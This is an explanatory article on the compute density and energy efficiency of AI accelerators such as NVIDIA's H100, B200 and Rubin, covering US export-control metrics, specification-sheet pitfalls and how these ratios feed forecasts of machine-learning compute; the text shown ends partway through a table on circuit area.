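# Compute density of AI accelerators and forecasts of available machine-learning compute

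## What compute density measures and why a forecast needs it

Compute density is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do each second per square millimetre of its silicon. People mostly use the term for accelerators, the chips that train and run machine-learning models. These include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs) such as NVIDIA's H100. Energy efficiency is the amount of arithmetic a chip does per joule of electricity. Engineers use these two ratios to compare chips, and forecasters use them to turn a supply of silicon or electricity into an estimate of how much computing power the world will have for AI.

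The second use can lead to mistakes because a factory's output of silicon limits computing power only if nothing else runs out first. Chip-packaging capacity, the special memory chips need, electricity, or money might run out sooner. Density is the right number to multiply by only when silicon area is the scarce input; otherwise the forecast needs a different ratio.

### What an accelerator does

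A neural network spends most of its arithmetic on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To get one entry of the product, a chip takes a row from one table and a column from the other, multiplies their entries pair by pair and keeps a running total. Each step, D = A × B + C, is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). By industry convention, one MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each therefore takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, MACs, which is about 137 billion floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second (tera-FLOP/s) would finish in about 0.14 milliseconds.

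Most of these steps are independent, so a chip can do thousands at once. An accelerator is essentially a chip filled with MAC hardware. On the H100, that hardware sits in 528 blocks that NVIDIA (2022) calls Tensor Cores.

A die is a piece of silicon that the factory cuts from a round wafer. The H100's die measures 814 mm² and holds 80 billion transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes it on a process called 4N. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a newer node usually fits more transistors into each square millimetre. Node names such as N5 and N3 no longer correspond to any physical length on the chip. A package, the housing that goes onto the circuit board, may hold several dies.

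High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the die in the same package. It consists of stacks of memory chips wired closely to the processor. The H100 has five stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes and deliver 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the chip's arithmetic rate by this memory rate gives about 295 16-bit operations per byte delivered. A workload that does fewer operations than that on each byte it fetches leaves MAC units idle, however many fit on the die.

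A number format sets how many bits represent each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses eight. Eight-bit numbers are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but they take half the storage and the H100 processes them twice as fast. Rated chip power, which manufacturers list as thermal design power, is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. NVIDIA's specification page lists it as up to 700 watts for the SXM version of the H100, which is made for large servers.

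### The H100 in every unit

With those terms in place the two main ratios are simple:

- compute density = dense peak MACs per second ÷ die area
- energy efficiency = FLOP per second ÷ watts = FLOP per joule

An accelerator's dense peak is its maximum rate without sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when a network's zeros fall in a suitable pattern. NVIDIA's specification page lists 1,979 tera-FLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit formats, with an asterisk because that figure includes sparsity. The dense peak is half as high, about 989 tera-FLOP/s. (The 2022 announcement gave a preliminary figure of 1,000, which still appears in forecasts.) Real workloads reach only part of the dense peak, a share known as utilisation.

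A rate of 989 tera-FLOP/s is about 495 tera-MAC/s. Dividing that by 814 mm² gives a compute density of roughly 0.61 tera-MAC/s per mm². Dividing 989 tera-FLOP/s by 700 watts gives an energy efficiency of about 1.4 tera-FLOP per joule.

That last figure includes only the chip's own power. A data centre must also power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, budgets 1.0 kilowatt of data-centre power for each H100's worth of computing power in 2024. That is an average over many kinds of chip, so the gap between 700 and 1,000 watts is not purely overhead, but it shows roughly how large an error can come from confusing chip power with data-centre power.

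Density and efficiency can also move in opposite directions. NVIDIA sold the same die on a smaller card, the H100 PCIe, with 456 Tensor Cores active and a limit of 350 watts. According to NVIDIA's white paper, this card delivered 65% of the SXM version's performance for 50% of the power on a set of ten applications. By those figures, the PCIe card did 30% more work per joule than the SXM version but 35% less per square millimetre of die.

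### Total Processing Performance and the export rules

US export rules contain two further measures. The definitions stand in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which prints in full the control entry for advanced chips, 3A090. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that writes these controls.)

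- Total Processing Performance (TPP) = 2 × tera-MACs per second × bit length of the operation
- performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The H100's TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing that by its die area of 814 mm² gives a performance density of about 19.4. Multiplying by bit length puts number formats on one scale. In FP8, the H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is again about 15,800. When formats give different values, the highest counts, so an exporter cannot use the H100's 64-bit Tensor Core rate of 67 tera-FLOP/s, which would give a TPP of only about 4,300.

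A chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The milder category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both categories unless their TPP is at least 4,800. The H100 exceeds both the 4,800 TPP threshold and the 5.92 density threshold by a factor of 3.3. The factors match because 4,800 divided by 5.92 is 811 mm², almost exactly the area of the H100's die.

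The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the density test in October 2023, when it replaced an older list of criteria with these two categories. If the rule limited only total performance, a designer could split one big chip into several small ones, keep each under the limit and sell the buyer more of them. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the stricter category. The pieces would leave that category only if the chip were split into ten or more, each with a TPP below 1,600.

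The thresholds have outlasted several changes in policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to a list of conditions. The H100 is under both limits. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, covers foreign data centres, extra destination countries and the duties of chip foundries. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the chip thresholds.

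### How the counting changes the answer

An H100's compute density depends on what is counted. The last two columns apply the TPP formula to each rate, but only the dense rows are valid under the export rules.

| Counting method | Tera-FLOP/s | Tera-MAC/s per mm² | TPP formula | TPP formula per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 0.61 | 15,800 | 19.4 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 1.22 | 31,700 | 38.9 |
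| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 1.22 | 15,800 | 19.4 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 2.43 | 31,700 | 38.9 |

Comparing an old chip's dense 16-bit rate with a new chip's sparse 8-bit rate shows a fourfold gain even if the two chips are identical. TPP removes the twofold gain due to the number format, and the dense-only rule removes the twofold gain due to sparsity.

Area is harder to define than performance. Under the export rules, applicable die area includes all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors, which covers every leading-edge node of the past decade. It excludes the memory chips in the HBM stacks. A hypothetical package with two H100 dies would have a TPP of 31,700, an area of 1,628 mm² and a density of 19.4, the same as a single H100's. Dividing its performance by the area of only one die would make the density appear to double. Adding a 200 mm² input/output die to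 a single H100 can lower the density without changing the MAC hardware. The density falls to 15.6 if the added die is made on a modern node, but stays at 19.4 if it is made on an old planar one, because planar area does not count.

Recent accelerators have gained performance partly by using more silicon. In April 2025, Dean projected that NVIDIA's R200 would have six times the H100's 16-bit performance and about 2.4 times its die area, so he counted only a 2.5-fold gain in compute density in his forecast.

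### The binding input

Every forecast of computing power rests on one identity:

**compute built = amount of the binding input × compute per unit of that input**

The binding input is the scarce one, the one that sets how much anybody can build. Written for three candidates:

- area: FLOP/s = mm² of die × FLOP/s per mm²
- electricity: FLOP/s = watts × FLOP/s per watt
- money: FLOP/s = dollars × FLOP/s per dollar

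All three lines give the same total for a fleet of chips that already exists, but different totals for a future fleet. A forecaster guesses at each supply, each line then gives a ceiling, and the lowest ceiling determines how much gets built.

Suppose a company can get enough silicon for two million H100 dies but has only 700 megawatts to run the chips. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so electricity limits the company to one million. If engineers doubled compute density without changing the energy used per operation, the silicon would be enough for four million H100s' worth of computing. But each die would do twice the work and draw 1,400 watts, so the 700 megawatts would run only half a million dies, equivalent to one million H100s. The company would save some money by using less silicon but gain no computing power. If engineers instead doubled energy efficiency and left density unchanged, the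 same 700 megawatts would run two million H100s' worth, exactly what the silicon allows.

Compute density and energy efficiency are linked through heat. Dividing density, counted in FLOP at two per MAC, by efficiency gives watts per square millimetre, about 0.86 for the H100. If density alone rises, this figure rises in proportion, and the chip needs more cooling. New process nodes have usually improved density and efficiency together, so it is easy to mistake a historical trend in one for a trend in the other.

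Density has a weaker and less direct effect on how much compute a budget buys. Dean estimates the full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power at $40,000 in 2024 and expects it to fall to $15,000 in 2027. At those prices, a billion dollars buys 25,000 H100s' worth in 2024 and about 67,000 in 2027. Denser chips lower the cost because each unit of computing power needs less silicon, but the cost also includes memory, packaging, networking, buildings and the seller's margin.

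The same identity applies to packaging and HBM, with compute per package or per memory stack as the multiplier. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the effect of exporting the H200, a later relative of the H100 that uses the same type of memory stack as NVIDIA's newer B200. If the supply of that memory cannot grow at all, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together would have had 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s. A memory stack therefore yields 1.7 times as much computing power in a B200 as in an H200, a comparison that doesn't depend on die area. Completely fixed memory supply is a strong assumption, though, and any slack in supply would reduce the loss.

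Dean forecasts compute by multiplying silicon area by compute density, even though he judges wafer production very unlikely to be the bottleneck before the end of 2027. For 2027, he multiplies silicon equal to 25 million H100 dies by an average density 2.4 times the H100's, and gets new chips equivalent to 60 million H100s. He derives the growth in area from packaging and HBM, so the area in his model is the area that manufacturers can package and supply with memory. Multiplying it by density is sound only if a denser die does not also need more packaging capacity or more memory, and denser dies often do.

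### H100-equivalents

To add up GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators, forecasters need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Dean calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its TPP by 15,800. He excludes chips with a TPP under 4,000 or a performance density under 4, cutoffs he set just below NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. TPP can also be added up across whole data centres. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 export rule sets its licence requirement for remote access at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones.

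Other conversions use the 16-bit rate or the 8-bit rate, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more. The A100 has a dense 16-bit rate of 312 tera-FLOP/s, which makes it 0.32 of an H100. Its 8-bit integer rate, 624 trillion operations per second, is also 0.32 of the H100's, and TPP gives the same ratio. But the A100 has no FP8 mode, so a developer who runs models in FP8 on an H100 and has to use FP16 on an A100 will find the A100 worth only 0.16 of an H100. NVIDIA's comparison gives both ratios, 3.2 times for the same format and 6.4 times for FP8 against FP16, and its headline claim of "approximately 6x" uses the FP8-to-FP16 comparison. A million A100s therefore count as either 315,000 or 158,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which formats are compared.

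For newer chips, the three conversions can give three different results. Suppose a hypothetical accelerator for running models has dense rates of 500 tera-FLOP/s in 16-bit, 2,000 in 8-bit and 6,000 in 4-bit. It equals half an H100 by 16-bit performance, one H100 by 8-bit performance and one and a half H100s by TPP, which is highest in the 4-bit mode (6,000 × 4 = 24,000).

None of these conversions is correct in general. By convention, TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. This undervalues 4-bit operations for a developer whose model works just as well in four bits, and overvalues them for one who can't use them because the training run needs 16 bits. All three conversions also leave out memory. Dean considers TPP most relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference (running finished models), but he uses memory bandwidth instead when he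 estimates how many copies of a model a company could run at once.

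## What chip specifications show about density and energy efficiency

Repeating the H100 calculation for another chip requires its dense peak rate, die area and rated power. NVIDIA publishes peak rates for all its recent data-centre chips, but it did not disclose a die area when it announced Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Density figures for its newer chips therefore rely on estimates of die area.

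### Five NVIDIA chips

The table gives peak dense throughput in tera-FLOP/s and covers only floating-point formats. The last two columns each give two values, one for 16-bit arithmetic and one for the shortest floating-point format the chip supports.

| Chip | Year | TSMC node | Die area (mm²) | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Power (W) | Tera-MAC/s per mm² (16-bit / shortest) | Tera-FLOP per joule (16-bit / shortest) |
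|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7N | 826 | 312 | none | none | 400 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 814 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 700 | 0.61 / 1.22 | 1.4 / 2.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 1,600 (estimate) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 9.0 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4NP | 1,600 (estimate) | 2,500 (derived) | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,400 | 0.78 / 4.7 | 1.8 / 10.7 |
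| Rubin | 2026 | N3P | 1,600 (estimate) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800 (assumed) | 1.25 / 10.9 | 2.2 / 19.4 |

The A100 and H100 areas come from Smith (2024), *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. For Blackwell, NVIDIA told the press only that the package holds two "reticle-sized" dies. The reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, is 858 mm² according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI. Smith inferred that each Blackwell die measures somewhere over 800 mm². HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives around 800 mm² for each of Rubin's two dies. Two dies at the full reticle limit would cover 1,716 mm², which would make the densities in the last three rows about 7% lower.

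The B300 row gives figures for the chip as NVIDIA sells it in the GB300, a module that combines two of these GPUs with a general-purpose processor. NVIDIA rates that version at up to 1,400 watts and 15,000 tera-FLOP/s at 4-bit precision, but lists 13,500 tera-FLOP/s per chip in the eight-GPU HGX server. The 16-bit figure for the GB300 version is half its 8-bit rate, the same ratio as in the HGX listing.

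Rubin's 1,800 watts is the power per GPU that NVIDIA assumed for a performance comparison in its June 2026 datasheet, not a rated power. The datasheet also labels all of Rubin's specifications preliminary. The process node, TSMC's N3P, comes from a trade-press article, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026).

The table covers only one company's flagship chips, so it cannot show whether Google's TPUs followed the same path. It also starts after Volta, the generation in which NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores, so it leaves out any increase in density from their introduction.

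### More silicon in the B200

A B200 does 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, but it has about twice the silicon area. Its density, meaning 16-bit throughput per unit of area, is only 16% higher, or 8% higher if both its dies are as large as the reticle limit allows. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of area and density add up to the total gain, the extra area accounts for 82% to 91% of the gain per chip. A forecaster who mistook the 2.3-fold gain for a gain in density would predict nearly twice as much computing power from each wafer as the B200 offers.

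Density also depends on how NVIDIA configures the silicon. Smith lists three products that use the same pair of Blackwell dies:

- The B100, at 700 watts, does 3,500 tera-FLOP/s in eight bits.
- The B200, at 1,000 watts, does 4,500.
- Each GPU in the GB200, at about 1,200 watts, does 5,000.

8-bit density rises from 1.09 tera-MAC/s per mm² in the B100 to 1.56 in the GB200, while energy efficiency falls from 5.0 to 4.2 tera-FLOP per joule. The B100 is less dense than the H100, which reaches 1.22 in the same format. Smith could not tell whether the faster versions run at higher clock speeds or have more of their Tensor Cores switched on. Either way, a die's density depends on how it is configured. Buyers would prefer the 700-watt B100 if they were short of electricity and the 1,200-watt GB200 if they were short of chips.

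### How fast density has grown

Growth depends heavily on the format and on the starting year. These rates come from the chips in the table, with the 1,600 mm² estimate for the newer ones:

| Measure, per mm² of die | From | To | Total change | Annual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | A100, 2020 | Rubin, 2026 | 6.6× | +37% |
| Shortest floating-point format | A100, 2020 | Rubin, 2026 | 58× | +97% |
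| TPP (operations × bit length) | A100, 2020 | Rubin, 2026 | 14.5× | +56% |
| 16-bit floating point | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | 2.1× | +20% |
| 8-bit floating point | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | 4.5× | +46% |
| 8-bit integer | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | 0.06× | −50% |

If the dies reach the reticle limit, the growth rates for the floating-point formats and TPP each fall by about two percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between the rows. Epoch AI's 2023 study fits separate trends to performance and die size but not to density. The rates here are calculated from endpoints and have no error bars.

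Over the six years, density in the shortest format grew almost nine times as much as density in 16-bit arithmetic. A factor of four comes from counting operations on short numbers as equal to operations on long ones, since the A100's shortest floating-point format has 16 bits and Rubin's has four. The remaining factor of 2.2 arises because NVIDIA chose to speed up Rubin's short formats far more than its long ones. Halving the number of bits doubles the rate on the H100 and B200, but Rubin's 8-bit rate is 4.4 times its 16-bit rate. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, finds that Rubin's dense 4-bit and 8-bit rates are about 3.5 times those of the GPUs in the GB200, but its 16-bit rate is only about 1.6 times as high.

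Measuring growth in the shortest format from the A100's 8-bit integer rate, 624 trillion operations per second, would lower it from 97% a year to 75%. That may be the fairer comparison for a company that ran its models in 8-bit integers in 2020 and runs them in 4-bit floating point now. It doesn't help a company that still wants to use 8-bit integers, because NVIDIA lists Rubin at 250 trillion such operations per second, an eighth of the H100's rate from about twice the silicon. The rate for the 64-bit Tensor Core arithmetic that scientists use for simulation also fell, from 67 tera-FLOP/s on the H100 to 33 on Rubin, not counting a higher rate that NVIDIA obtains by emulating 64-bit arithmetic on other hardware.

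A forecaster cannot assume that any of the growth rates in the table will continue. The 97% rate depends on using fewer bits per number, and there is little room left to cut them, because a 4-bit number has 16 possible values and a 2-bit number would have four. The 16-bit rate is for arithmetic that NVIDIA no longer favours. It also averages uneven growth of 79% a year from the A100 to the H100, 8% a year from the H100 to the B200, and 33% a year from the B200 to Rubin.

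Rubin's specifications also provide a check on Dean's projection of a 2.5-fold gain in density over the H100. Rubin has four times the H100's 16-bit performance and about twice its area, so its density is 2.1 times the H100's, a little below the projection. Dean counts H100-equivalents by TPP, however, and by that measure one Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s and has 4.5 times the H100's density, far above the projection.

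### How fast energy efficiency has grown

NVIDIA's chips have stopped gaining efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic. Efficiency rose from 0.78 tera-FLOP per joule for the A100 to 1.4 for the H100 and 2.3 for the B200, then dropped to 1.8 for the B300. Rubin reaches 2.2 at the assumed 1,800 watts, no better than the B200 two years earlier. Efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic has grown much more, 3.4-fold from the H100 to Rubin, or 36% a year. In each chip's shortest floating-point format, efficiency has grown about 25-fold since the A100.

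All the figures above use chip power. For the whole site, NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per GPU. Dividing Rubin's dense peaks by 2,500 watts gives 1.6 tera-FLOP per joule in 16 bits and 14 in four bits. Both results are probably too high, because the GPU count assumes the use of MaxLPS, NVIDIA's power-management system. NVIDIA says MaxLPS can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget by running them at more efficient settings. NVIDIA expects minimal impact on real workloads, but a chip held below full power may not reach its listed peak.

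### Trends across 47 accelerators

Five chips from one company are weak evidence of a trend. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI examined 47 accelerators that researchers commonly chose for machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023, and compared them with 1,948 other GPUs. Epoch AI took peak rates from specification sheets, fitted growth trends, and estimated the uncertainty by refitting on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

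| Characteristic | Doubling time in years (90% range) | Annual growth | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit performance | 2.3 (2.1 to 2.6) | 35% | 45 |
| 32-bit energy efficiency | 3.0 (2.7 to 3.3) | 26% | 43 |
| Memory capacity | 4 (3 to 6) | 19% | 47 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 (3 to 5) | 19% | 47 |

The performance and efficiency trends are for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use Tensor Cores. Only eight chips in the data had a 16-bit Tensor Core rate, too few to fit a trend, so Epoch AI instead compared formats on the same chip. It found that 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic ran about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on average, and 15 times as fast on the H100. The 32-bit trends do not include this gain from changing formats. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate.

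Die size rose only slightly over the period, according to the study's appendix, so until 2023 performance per chip was a tolerable stand-in for performance per square millimetre. It no longer is, because NVIDIA now puts two full-sized dies in one package. Epoch AI's data includes an earlier case of the same problem. The largest "die" listed is the Tesla K80's, at 1,122 mm², which is more than a lithography machine can print at once. That figure is the combined area of the two chips on the K80 card.

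NVIDIA's flagship chips have since fallen below the trend in 32-bit performance and exceeded the trends in memory capacity and bandwidth. Ordinary 32-bit performance rose from 67 tera-FLOP/s on the H100 to 130 on Rubin, less than a doubling in four years, and nearly all of the gain came from extra silicon. Doubling every four years would have taken memory capacity from the H100's 80 gigabytes to 160 by 2026, and memory bandwidth from 3.35 terabytes per second to 6.7. Rubin has 288 gigabytes and, according to the June datasheet, 22 terabytes per second. A forecast that still used the 2023 rates would put too much weight on 32-bit performance, which hardly matters for AI, and would underestimate the memory available per chip.

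### Average chips and leading chips

A year later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported a doubling time of about two years for energy efficiency, compared with three years in the earlier study. Over a decade, efficiency would grow about tenfold at the slower rate and 29-fold at the faster one.

The 2023 trend is for 32-bit arithmetic, while the 2024 figure is for 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic, which chipmakers were improving faster. The samples also differ. A trend fitted to every chip in common use, including gaming cards, tracks the typical chip, while a frontier trend tracks only the best ones and can rise faster if the gap between the best and the typical widens. A frontier trend also never falls, because a new chip that is less efficient than an older one, as the B300 is in 16-bit arithmetic, lowers only the average.

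In October 2024 the most efficient accelerators on Epoch AI's list were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 tera-FLOP per joule, and the H100, at 1.4. Epoch AI thought Blackwell might do better, depending on its power consumption, and the B200 narrowly did. If efficiency had grown by 40% a year from the H100 onwards, a 2026 chip would reach 5.4 tera-FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin could match that only if it ran at full speed on less than 750 watts. Its actual power draw may not be exactly 1,800 watts, but it is very unlikely to be that low. NVIDIA's chips are therefore not on the 40% trend unless the comparison switches to shorter number formats, though another company's chip might be.

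The choice of growth rate therefore matters for any forecast in which electricity is the limiting input. From 2026 to 2031, arithmetic per watt would increase 3.2-fold at 26% annual growth and 5.4-fold at 40%. At 12%, the annual growth in 16-bit arithmetic per watt for NVIDIA's chips since 2022, it would increase only 1.8-fold.

Epoch AI now points readers of the 2023 study to a database of over 180 accelerators. It includes a chip if somebody used it to train a notable model, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly built it for that purpose. The researchers take performance and die size from datasheets and leave a field empty if they find no figure. The database is much better than the 2023 study for looking up a current chip, but a density trend fitted to it would have to leave out every chip with no published die size, including some of the most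 important recent ones.

### The Lincoln Laboratory surveys

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has surveyed a much wider range of hardware since 2019. The latest edition, *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), lists more than 120 commercial products, from sub-watt chips that detect spoken commands to data-centre systems that draw several kilowatts. Ten are Google TPUs, including every generation from the first to the seventh.

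Their main chart plots peak operations per second against peak power, both on logarithmic scales. Chips with the same energy efficiency lie on the same diagonal, so readers can see whether a large chip is more efficient than a small one or just bigger. Each marker's shape shows the number format, and its colour shows whether the power figure covers a chip, a card or a complete system, which plain lists of FLOP per watt often omit. A system's figure includes processors, fans and power supplies, so its accelerators look less efficient than the same accelerators rated alone.

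The survey shows the state of the market in the summer of 2025 but not a growth rate. Reuther and colleagues remove products that their makers have superseded or stopped selling, so the old, inefficient chips needed to measure a trend gradually disappear. They also plot each product in the format that suits inference best, usually 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating point, so neighbouring markers may show performance in different formats. The chart does not plot die area. The survey comes closest to addressing density when it remarks that Groq's accelerator, made on an old 12-nanometre process, often outperforms rivals with smaller circuits.

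### Reading a specification sheet

NVIDIA lists the HGX B200's 4-bit rate with and without sparsity, but lists its 8-bit and 16-bit rates only with sparsity, so readers must halve them to get the dense rates. The sparse rate is also no longer always twice the dense rate. At 4 bits, the ratio is 2 on the B200, 1.33 on the B300 and 1.43 on Rubin. As a result, NVIDIA's 4-bit figure for the HGX versions stays the same from the B200 to the B300 with sparsity, but rises 50% without it.

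Rubin's headline rate of 50,000 tera-FLOP/s is for sparse arithmetic, and its dense rate is 35,000. NVIDIA has a reasonable case for quoting the higher figure, because Rubin's hardware, as NVIDIA describes it, compresses data into the required pattern of zeros while the model runs, whereas older chips needed a network that already had that pattern. But the higher figure is a peak for only some of the work. In NVIDIA's example, from the part of a language model that relates words to one another, one of the two large multiplications uses the compressed data and the other stays dense. NVIDIA's claim that Rubin has ten times the B200's inference throughput also compares sparse 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin with dense 4-bit arithmetic on the B200.

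Specification sheets can also be wrong or out of date. A 2025 NVIDIA document on the HGX B200's carbon footprint lists the server's ordinary 32-bit rate as 600 peta-FLOP/s. The main product page lists 600 tera-FLOP/s, which is a thousand times less and clearly the right figure. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second in the June datasheet but 19.2 on NVIDIA's product page for the 72-GPU rack, although both list the same arithmetic rates. If the lower figure is right, a forecast of inference speed that used the June figure would be about 15% too high.

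A chip's rated power is a cooling requirement, not a measurement of consumption. Epoch AI notes that a chip often draws more than its rating at momentary peaks and less on average, and that companies build in different safety margins. It considers the rating a reasonable approximation for accelerators that run non-stop, but advises against using it for exact comparisons. A 10% difference in FLOP per joule between an NVIDIA chip and a Google chip could come entirely from the companies' different safety margins.

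The choice of chips can also bias the results. Epoch AI's 47 chips are ones researchers used, and researchers tend to pick the best hardware. That raises the level of the trend line but apparently not its slope, since 32-bit performance doubled at nearly the same rate among the 1,948 other GPUs. The flagship table is more biased because it leaves out the cheaper and cut-down chips that data centres also buy. Estimating installed computing power requires the average over all chips sold, which stays below the newest flagship's level for as long as older chips remain in service.

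## Where the gains came from

A chip's dense peak is the number of MACs it does in each clock cycle multiplied by its clock speed. Engineers can raise the peak by running the clock faster or by adding more MAC units. Smaller transistors, shorter number formats and simpler control circuits make room for more units in the same area of silicon, so they raise compute density. A larger die, or a second die in the package, adds units but does not change density.

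### Dally's breakdown

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave the best-known estimate of how much each change contributed. In his 2023 conference keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, he charted a thousandfold gain in single-chip inference performance over about ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

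| Factor | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Raises dense compute density? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats (32-bit down to 8-bit, then 4-bit) | 16× | 32× | Yes, if operations on short numbers count in full |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Yes |
| Process node (28 nm to 5 nm, then 4 nm) | 2.5× | 3× | Yes |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | No |
| Die size | not listed | 2× | No |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

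The factors that raise density multiply to 500 for the H100 and 1,200 for the B200. By the B200, performance had risen 5,000-fold and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so power draw rose about fourfold.

Dally's factor for process is surprisingly small. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own write-up of the keynote, contrasts it with the previous generation of computer design, when engineers could rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster. But Dally's slides don't show how he derived the factors, and specification sheets allow a very different split. The K20X figure is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 does 67 tera-FLOP/s of the same arithmetic, 17 times as much, without using Tensor Cores, short formats or sparsity. Moving to 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic gives another factor of 15, 8-bit numbers give two, and sparsity gives two more. The product is again about 1,000, but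 this split leaves a factor of 17 for smaller transistors, larger dies, faster clocks and general design improvements, where Dally has 2.5 for process.

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) supports the larger figure. Rahman finds that 16-bit arithmetic performance grew 36% a year, or about 22-fold over a decade. He attributes this growth to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design, and counts Tensor Cores and specialised number formats as additional gains.

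The two splits differ because the causes overlap. Tensor Cores take up transistors, and only newer nodes could supply enough of them. If manufacturing had stopped at 28 nm, today's chips would therefore probably be slower by much more than Dally's 2.5×.

Sparsity, the easiest factor to dispute, requires two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to be zero. According to StatNano (2023), Dally said in the keynote that some networks can lose half or more of their neurons without losing accuracy. Networks that can't do this gain nothing from sparsity, and Epoch AI counts only dense performance in its trends. Shorter number formats are harder to dismiss. Whether Dally's 32× is progress depends on how often models work as well with four-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones.

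### Spreading the cost of an instruction

Before a processor does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a 45 nm process. One 16-bit multiply-accumulate (MAC) takes 1.5 picojoules, so an instruction that does a single MAC uses 20 times as much energy for overhead as for arithmetic.

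A matrix instruction has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic. If each MAC still takes 1.5 picojoules, the instruction performs about 73 of them, and the total energy per MAC falls from 31.5 picojoules to just under two. This sixteenfold reduction is close to the 12.5× in Dally's list. Matrix instructions also save silicon, because many MAC units share one set of control circuits.

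Google's TPUs get a similar saving from a systolic array, a grid of MAC units in which each unit passes its numbers to its neighbour instead of returning them to memory. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025) says that a grid of 256 by 256 units reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

Designers can't repeat the gain from cutting instruction overhead. Dally's 8-bit matrix instruction has an overhead of only 16%, so removing what remains would save about a seventh of the energy.

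### Why shorter numbers need so much less silicon

In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two 8-bit numbers need 64 single-bit products and two 4-bit numbers need 16. Each product takes a small circuit, and further circuits add up the rows. An adder processes each pair of digits only once. *Karatsuba Matrix Multiplication and its Efficient Custom Hardware Implementations* (2025) therefore models an adder's area as proportional to the number of bits, *w*, and a multiplier's as proportional to *w*².

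Dally's figures for circuits on a 45 nm process fit this rule fairly well:

| Circuit | Area (µm²) | Energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer adder | 137 | 0.1 |
| 8-bit integer adder | 36 | 0.03 |
| 32-bit integer multiplier | 3,495 | 3.1 |
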